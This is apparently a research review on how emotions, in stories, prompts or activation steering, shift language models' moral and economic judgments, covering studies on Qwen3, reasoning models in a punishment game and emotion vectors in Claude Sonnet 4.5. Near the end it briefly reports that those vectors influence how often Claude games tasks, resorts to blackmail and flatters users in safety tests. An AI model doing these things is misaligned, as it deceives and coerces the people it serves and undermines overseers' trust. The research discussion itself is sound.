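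### A feeling can be evidence

Saim and Jiang intended the emotions to have no direct connection to the ethics of the act, and they treat the models' shifts as a vulnerability. But a narrator's feeling about their own act is integral emotion, and it can reveal a motive. The template "Out of compassion, …" makes the motive explicit. A parent who cuts a daughter off from the internet out of compassion is presumably trying to protect her, while one who does it out of anger may be punishing her. Anyone who thinks motives matter has reason to judge the two differently.

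The experiment doesn't quite fit the psychological theory behind it, either. That theory, affect-as-information, holds that people use their own feelings as a guide when they evaluate something. In this experiment the feeling is the narrator's, and giving the model itself an emotion, by instruction or by steering, is a different experiment.

People infer character from what someone feels while acting. Ames and Johar, in *I'll Know What You're Like When I See How You Feel*, found that observers infer more about a person from behaviour accompanied by positive emotion, and less when the emotion is negative. Someone who smiles while hurting a friend therefore seems crueller than someone who looks upset. According to *Pleasure From Another's Pain*, people consider someone who takes pleasure in another person's serious harm immoral and even evil, including when the person taking pleasure did not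 cause the harm.

If models treat emotion as evidence in this way, its effect should depend on the act, so joy should make a kind act look better and a cruel one worse. If a model merely associates pleasant words with approval, joy should raise its ratings of both. Models seem to differ in this respect. Compassion raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings of unreasonable ETHICS claims by 1.47 points but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.48. Saim and Jiang think GPT-OSS-20B may have taken a warm feeling about an unjustified demand as a sign of moral obtuseness, which would be a judgement about the narrator's character.

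Simple association probably explains some of the shift in small models. Shaw and colleagues used unrelated unpleasant stories that contain nothing about anyone's motives, and these also made models, most of them small, more likely to condemn everyday acts.

Even a relevant feeling may matter for judging the person and not the act. Someone who regrets breaking a promise may deserve less blame, but the promise is still broken. A model asked how acceptable the act was could reasonably ignore the regret, and on that view both the models and the four annotators were too lenient. The phrasing makes this less clear, because the narrator of "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" regrets the act while doing it and may have felt they had little choice.

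An admission of guilt can also count against the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited Reddit posts to add lines such as "I feel like I messed up here", or to mention that friends disapproved or that the narrator had behaved this way before. Together, these edits moved verdicts towards blaming the narrator. Adding lines in which the narrator defended themselves raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers accept that these changes in verdict may be a reasonable response to new information.

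This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for remorse. Those models had to identify who was at fault, and "I messed up" answers that question directly, whereas a feeling of remorse may soften a judgement of how bad the act was. To test whether an emotion affects ratings as evidence or only by association, an experimenter could state the motive in every version and attribute the emotion to something unrelated, as in "Still happy about winning a race, I …". If the emotion still raised the rating, that would be hard to justify.

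### Whether models overlook emotional cues

Saim and Jiang contrast their result with *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), which they cite as finding that models overlook emotional cues people rely on. If so, models were too sensitive to emotion in Saim and Jiang's study and not sensitive enough in the earlier one. However, the earlier article gives only limited support for their summary of it.

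Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave 10,826 full-length Reddit posts to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Llama 2, all now old. Their remark about emotional context comes from one post. An 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sister to go into a shop and buy her an emergency contraceptive, and the sister told her to do it herself. The top comment on Reddit condemned the sister because of what was at stake. Most of the models discussed the anxiety and the value of facing one's fears, but did not treat the contraceptive as important.

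The researchers chose this post because it was short and had produced five different verdicts, and they say further work must establish how widely the observation holds. It's also debatable whether the models missed an emotional cue, because the risk of an unwanted pregnancy is a fact about consequences, and a model could overlook it without being insensitive to feelings.

The larger analysis used a program that looked for six moral themes in the explanations. Redditors' explanations mentioned feelings more often than the models' did. But when Redditors, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude Haiku mentioned feelings, they were much less likely to side with the narrator and more likely to blame them. The models therefore didn't ignore feelings, but this is only a correlation. Because the explanations justify a verdict, the decision to blame someone may have led the model to mention hurt feelings. When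 the researchers looked for the themes in the posts instead, the links with blame were generally weaker or not significant.

Models could still overreact to some emotions and miss others. In the one-sentence stories, the narrator names their own emotion, often at the start. In the contraceptive post, the model has to infer the sister's fear from what she asked for. A model that responds strongly to the word "fear" might miss fear that nobody mentions. Length may also matter, since a single word makes up much more of a short sentence than of a long post. Shaw and colleagues found that unrelated emotional stories still changed verdicts on full Reddit posts, but not in a consistent direction across models.

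To test whether a model overreacts to emotion words and misses implied feelings, researchers could write each story in three ways. In one, the narrator says she felt afraid. In another, her hands shake and she keeps checking the door. In the third, nothing suggests fear. If the model does both, its rating should change, compared with the third version, when the narrator names her fear but not when her hands shake, while people's ratings should change about equally in both cases.

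## Models prompted or steered towards anger, fear and other emotions

Psychologists can also keep the dilemma the same and change the mood of the person judging it. In *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) showed 79 people five minutes of either comedy from *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a small Spanish village. They then presented the footbridge and switch cases among some non-moral stories. Three of the 38 people who had watched the documentary called pushing the man appropriate, compared with 10 of the 41 who had watched the comedy.

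Valdesolo and DeSteno had predicted this because they thought amusement would offset some of the bad feeling that comes from imagining pushing someone to his death. They expected no effect on the switch case, which provokes less of that feeling. About nine in ten people in both groups approved of flipping the switch.

The evidence is weak, though, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one of the ten had answered differently. The published counts also contain an error. The documentary group has 38 members for the footbridge case and 40 for the switch, even though the footbridge counts already include all 79 people.

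There seems to be no exact replication, but *To push or not to push?* (Pastötter, Gleixner and colleagues, 2013) reports two larger experiments in which the effect appeared or reversed depending on how the question was worded. In one, 400 people listened to cheerful Mozart or to Barber's mournful *Adagio for Strings* before reading the footbridge case. Half were asked whether it was appropriate to be active and push the man, and the cheerful group approved of pushing more often than the sad group. The other half were asked whether it was appropriate to be passive and not push him, and the cheerful group was less willing to push than the sad group. The second experiment, with 360 people and a neutral mood for comparison, gave the same pattern.

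Pastötter and colleagues conclude that a good mood strengthens whatever thought the question brings to mind, and that a bad mood weakens it. Cheerful people said yes more often, whichever action "yes" stood for. If the comedy clip worked in the same way, its effect had little to do with an aversion to pushing.

*Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2018) reports a different result from six experiments with 727 people. In an analysis using the CNI model, happiness made people less sensitive to moral rules but did not change their concern for consequences or their preference for inaction. This fits poorly with the idea that happy people are simply readier to say yes, which should have weakened their preference for inaction. Sadness and anger had no detectable effect.

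The other findings also can't be explained just by whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, describes one study in which guilt made people more sensitive to moral rules and another in which envy made them less so. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* reports that amusement makes breaking a rule seem more acceptable, while elevation, the uplifting feeling of witnessing goodness, makes it seem less acceptable. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies, found that disgust made moral judgments only slightly harsher (d = 0.11), despite its reputation for doing so, and had almost no effect after correcting for publication bias (d = −0.01).

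So the evidence that moods affect people's moral judgments is much weaker than the evidence that people judge pushing and switching differently. If a model judges more harshly when told to be disgusted, that may reflect popular ideas about disgust rather than how people actually judge.

### What it means to give a model an emotion

A moral verdict that depends on incidental emotion, such as the mood from a comedy clip, is hard to defend. The same is true of a model's verdict if it shifts when the experimenter changes only the model's state and not the dilemma.

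It isn't obvious what such a state would be, because "emotion" can mean several things. A represented emotion is a pattern in a model's internal activity that carries information about an emotion, whether the user's, a fictional character's or one that suits the reply the model is about to write. A reported emotion is what the model writes when someone asks how it feels, like the distress ratings in the charity experiments. A felt emotion is an experience, such as dread on a high bridge. In people these usually occur together, although an actor can describe a terror he doesn't feel. Researchers can measure a model's represented and reported emotions, but neither measurement establishes that the model feels anything.

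The simplest way to assign an emotion to a model is to write "you are angry" in the prompt. The model can follow this instruction by predicting what an angry person would say. If its verdict then becomes harsher, this shows that the model can reproduce people's beliefs about anger.

### Prompting and steering compared in a small model

Mozikov and colleagues used prompts of this kind in EAI (2024), an early study of emotion in strategic games and ethical dilemmas. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, adopted the method and compared it with activation steering. Most of their results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can reason before it answers. To prompt the model, they told it to pretend to feel an emotion and gave it examples of emotional text. To steer it, they used texts labelled by emotion to find a direction in the model's activity for each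 emotion, then added that direction in two of its layers as it processed each word.

Prompting and steering produced very different written reasoning. In one example, a somewhat larger Qwen3 model had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. When prompted to be afraid, it wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human, inferred that frightened people want security, and chose the $100. When steered towards fear, it wrote that it was shaking, lost track of the question and repeatedly wrote questions about what it was supposed to choose.

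Tak and colleagues call the prompted version "thinking about emotion" and the steered version "emotional thinking". But the steered example also looks like output from a model that steering partly broke. Both methods made the model's preferences somewhat less consistent, and more so at higher strengths, so some of steering's effects may come from damage to the model's reasoning rather than from fear.

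Five of the tasks concerned morality or fairness. The table compares Qwen3-4B with the human findings that Tak and colleagues used as a benchmark.

| Task | Assigned emotion | People in earlier studies | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning acts in short stories | Disgust | Harsher | Harsher |
| Punishment in legal cases | Anger | Harsher | Harsher |
| Refusing an unfair share of money | Sadness or disgust | More refusals | More refusals |
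| Sharing money with another player | Sadness | More generous | More generous |
| Setting aid for welfare recipients | Anger | Less aid | Prompted: no clear change; steered: more aid |
| Setting aid for welfare recipients | Sadness | More aid | Prompted: no clear change; steered: more aid |

This looks like a fairly good match, but Tak and colleagues tested no people themselves, and some of the published findings are shaky. In the first row, Qwen3 matched an effect of disgust that may not exist. Steering is better evidence than prompting, because no instruction mentions the emotion. But the steering direction comes from human writing, and adding it could raise the ratings only because disgust and condemnation often appear together there.

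Disgust raised Qwen3's condemnation overall, but the model still tended to judge acts more harshly when it rated them as more harmful.

Tak and colleagues found that assigned emotions had more effect when models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, steering had mostly superficial effects in many tasks. The clearest evidence comes from gambling tasks, where the choices of models that answered without reasoning often depended little on what a gamble was worth. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B took gambles when the average winnings exceeded the safe option and otherwise refused them. When prompted to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Steering towards fear made it more cautious, but it still accepted the better gambles.

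Under the dual-process account, we would expect the opposite, because people use reasoning to override feelings. Tak and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model has room to rationalise the emotion, and that a prompted model uses it as a premise, as in "I feel afraid, so I should refuse". That is a plausible reading of the $100 example, but it may not apply to moral judgment. The emotional effects were less stable in stories than in gambles, and reasoning may have added to the instability. None of the tasks in *Sparks of Rationality* was a sacrificial dilemma, and reasoning hardly changed the effect of vivid suffering in the two models that Sauter and Schirmer tested.

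In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models towards different emotions in seven kinds of strategic game, some of which involve fairness or trust. The emotions changed the models' choices, but the effects were often unstable and sometimes opposite to what human research would predict. The choices were about strategy and money, so they provide little evidence about how emotions affect verdicts on killing.

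One of their checks shows that a model steered towards an emotion may not report that emotion. They added an emotion's direction to one layer of a Qwen2.5 model at a time, then had the model choose a label for its current state from six emotions and "neutral". The anger direction made "anger" the favoured label in at most 29 of the 88 layers they tried, and the fear direction made "fear" the favoured label in only 7. Perhaps the models represented fear without reporting it, or the direction didn't capture fear very well. In the games they steered several layers together, which may have worked better.

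### Paying to punish an unfair split

In those experiments the researchers chose the emotion. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, instead studied whether an emotion that arises from the situation itself affects what a model does. They used a game in which two players have earned 30 points together, and the first decides whether to split them equally or keep between 16 and 20. An observer with 10 points can pay a price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the first player's earnings to nothing. Neither the second player nor the observer gains any points from this.

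Deciding whether to punish someone is different from judging a dilemma, because an observer can condemn a 16–14 split and still think punishing it isn't worth 9 points. Nobody's life is at stake either, so the results bear only indirectly on the footbridge case.

The observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played as every human participant in turn, using that person's age, gender and questionnaire scores. One questionnaire measured how indignant a person gets about injustice done to others, and including its scores may have steered the models towards indignation. Every observer played 60 rounds, one for each combination of six splits and ten prices.

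In each round, observers reported their emotion after seeing the split and again after making their choice. They rated how pleasant it was (valence) and how intense it was (arousal), each from −100 to 100. Liu and colleagues used numbers to give the models less opportunity to repeat stock phrases about outrage.

The models reported more negative feelings about unfair splits than people did, by 19 to 48 points on average, and they punished much more often. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times people's, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. If people punished 30 per cent of the time, o3-mini would punish 83 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95 per cent. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing cost more. The models punished much more as soon as the split became 16–14, and greater inequality then made little difference.

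The table shows how emotion and price were related to punishing. The figures for being asked about emotion are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Observer | Correlation between valence and punishing | Change in odds of punishing when asked about emotion | Weight of emotion | Weight of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 2.0 times | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2.1 times | 0.57 | −0.23 |
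| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5.5 times | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 times | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 170 times | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues calculated the two weights by training a program to predict each decision from the unfairness of the split, the price of punishing and the two emotion ratings, then measuring how much each input contributed to the predictions. A positive weight means that a factor predicted more punishment, and a negative weight means that it predicted less. In people, price outweighed emotion. Emotion had the larger weight in every model except GPT-3.5, which punished more when punishing cost more.

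A model's emotion ratings may only restate how unfair the split was. Suppose a model reports −80 for every unfair split and 60 for every equal one, and punishes every unfair split. A program could predict its decisions perfectly from either the emotion or the split, and the weight it gave each would not show what caused the decisions. "Emotion outweighed cost" could then mean only that unfairness outweighed cost.

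The models' weaker response to price is more reliable evidence, but the explanation doesn't have to be emotional, because points are worth nothing to a model. However, people still took the price into account even though each point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan.

Liu and colleagues also found that the link from unfairness through emotion to punishment weakened in people as the price of punishing rose, but strengthened in the two reasoning models. They take this as a sign that simulated emotion overpowers the models' sensitivity to cost. Another possibility is that these models punish nearly every unfair split when punishing is cheap, whatever emotion they have reported. Their decisions would then vary more when it is expensive, giving the emotion ratings more variation to predict.

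To test whether emotion has a causal effect, Liu and colleagues had the models play again without being asked about emotion, and compared this with 76 new human participants who played with and without the question. Asking the question increased punishment in people and in all four models. The researchers describe this as the first causal evidence that emotion guides models' moral decisions. But they only varied whether the question was asked, and asking about feelings also implies that feelings should matter.

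The order of the models in the table makes it harder to accept their interpretation that asking about emotion brought out an emotion that then led to punishment. If that were so, the question should have had the most effect on the models whose reported emotions were most closely linked to punishment. The order is exactly the reverse. The question affected GPT-3.5 most, although its reported emotions were barely related to its decisions, and affected o3-mini least, although it had the closest link. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that the question changed behaviour in some other way.

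A second group of people solved simple sums on the same kind of grid instead of rating emotions, and they punished less than the people who reported emotions (d = 0.19). Filling in a grid alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect in people. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison for the models, where it matters more because irrelevant changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answers.

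### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers look inside models for emotion-like processes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. It was among the leading models when they began, though newer ones have since replaced it. They built what they call emotion vectors in these steps:

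1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had Claude write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this gave 1,200 stories per emotion.
3. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each story. They skipped the first 49 tokens (words or parts of words), so that the emotion would be clear by the time they started, and averaged the rest.
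4. They averaged the results for all the stories about one emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. This leaves whatever is distinctive about, say, fear.
5. They removed the patterns that were most prominent in emotionally neutral text, since these probably have nothing to do with emotion.

The result is a list of numbers for each emotion. Researchers can measure how closely the model's activity at any point in a text matches the list for fear, or add that list to the activity to steer the model towards fear.

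The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed the dose to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the vector for "terrified" became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The vector reflected the model's assessment of the situation rather than the user's stated feeling.

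At each point in a text, however, the vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant there, rather than a lasting mood. That emotion might belong to the user, to a character or to the reply Claude is about to give. The vectors' activity just before a reply began predicted the reply's emotional content well (a correlation of 0.87). Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a pattern that would stay active for as long as a speaker was in a given emotional state. They found nothing convincing, and so no direct equivalent of the good mood that lasts from a comedy clip to a dilemma. The model could still keep track of a speaker's emotional state by using earlier text.

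To see whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers, the researchers wrote 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings chess players get from their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

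They then steered the model on only half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector as the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that wins half its comparisons would win 77 per cent after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across 35 vectors, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it most when added (r = 0.85). This is better causal evidence than anything in *Outraged AI*, because the researchers changed the represented emotion without changing the prompt.

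However, the vector was added only at the words describing the activity, so the result isn't quite evidence about mood. The effect may resemble that of describing the activity in more pleasant or more threatening terms. In people, that would be closer to integral emotion than to the incidental kind that a comedy clip produces.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often Claude games its tasks, resorts to blackmail and flatters users in safety tests. They call this pattern "functional emotions" and stress that it doesn't imply the model feels anything.

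### Testing the vectors on vivid dilemmas

These preference experiments involved no sacrificial dilemmas, so they don't show whether emotion vectors explain why vivid suffering changes a model's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be a good model to test, because vivid suffering affected its verdicts in Sauter and Schirmer's experiment. The test would require access to the model's internal activity.

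Researchers would need to show that emotion vectors such as "afraid" or "desperate" are more active when Claude reads a vivid version of a dilemma than when it reads a neutral version with the same facts and length. They would also need to show that the verdict changes most on the dilemmas where this activity differs most. Even then, the link between activity and verdicts would be only a correlation, since vivid wording changes many other things inside the model.

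Removing the extra emotional activity while Claude reads the vivid version would be the decisive test. If the emotion vectors cause the shift in verdict, removing that activity should move the verdict back towards the neutral version's, and adding it to the neutral version should produce the shift without any vivid wording. Sauter and Schirmer did something close to this when they steered Llama, but they built their steering direction from the dilemmas themselves. The emotion vectors come from separate stories, so they wouldn't have a change of verdict built into them.

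An important control would be to add equally large directions unrelated to emotion, which would show how much any disturbance changes the verdict. Half of the questions should be about not pushing, in case steering only makes the model say yes more often. Researchers could also add fear at different places in the text. Fear added at the words describing the man on the bridge should make Claude less willing to push him, while fear added at the words describing the five workers should make it more willing. If steering simply made Claude favor action, approval would rise in both cases.
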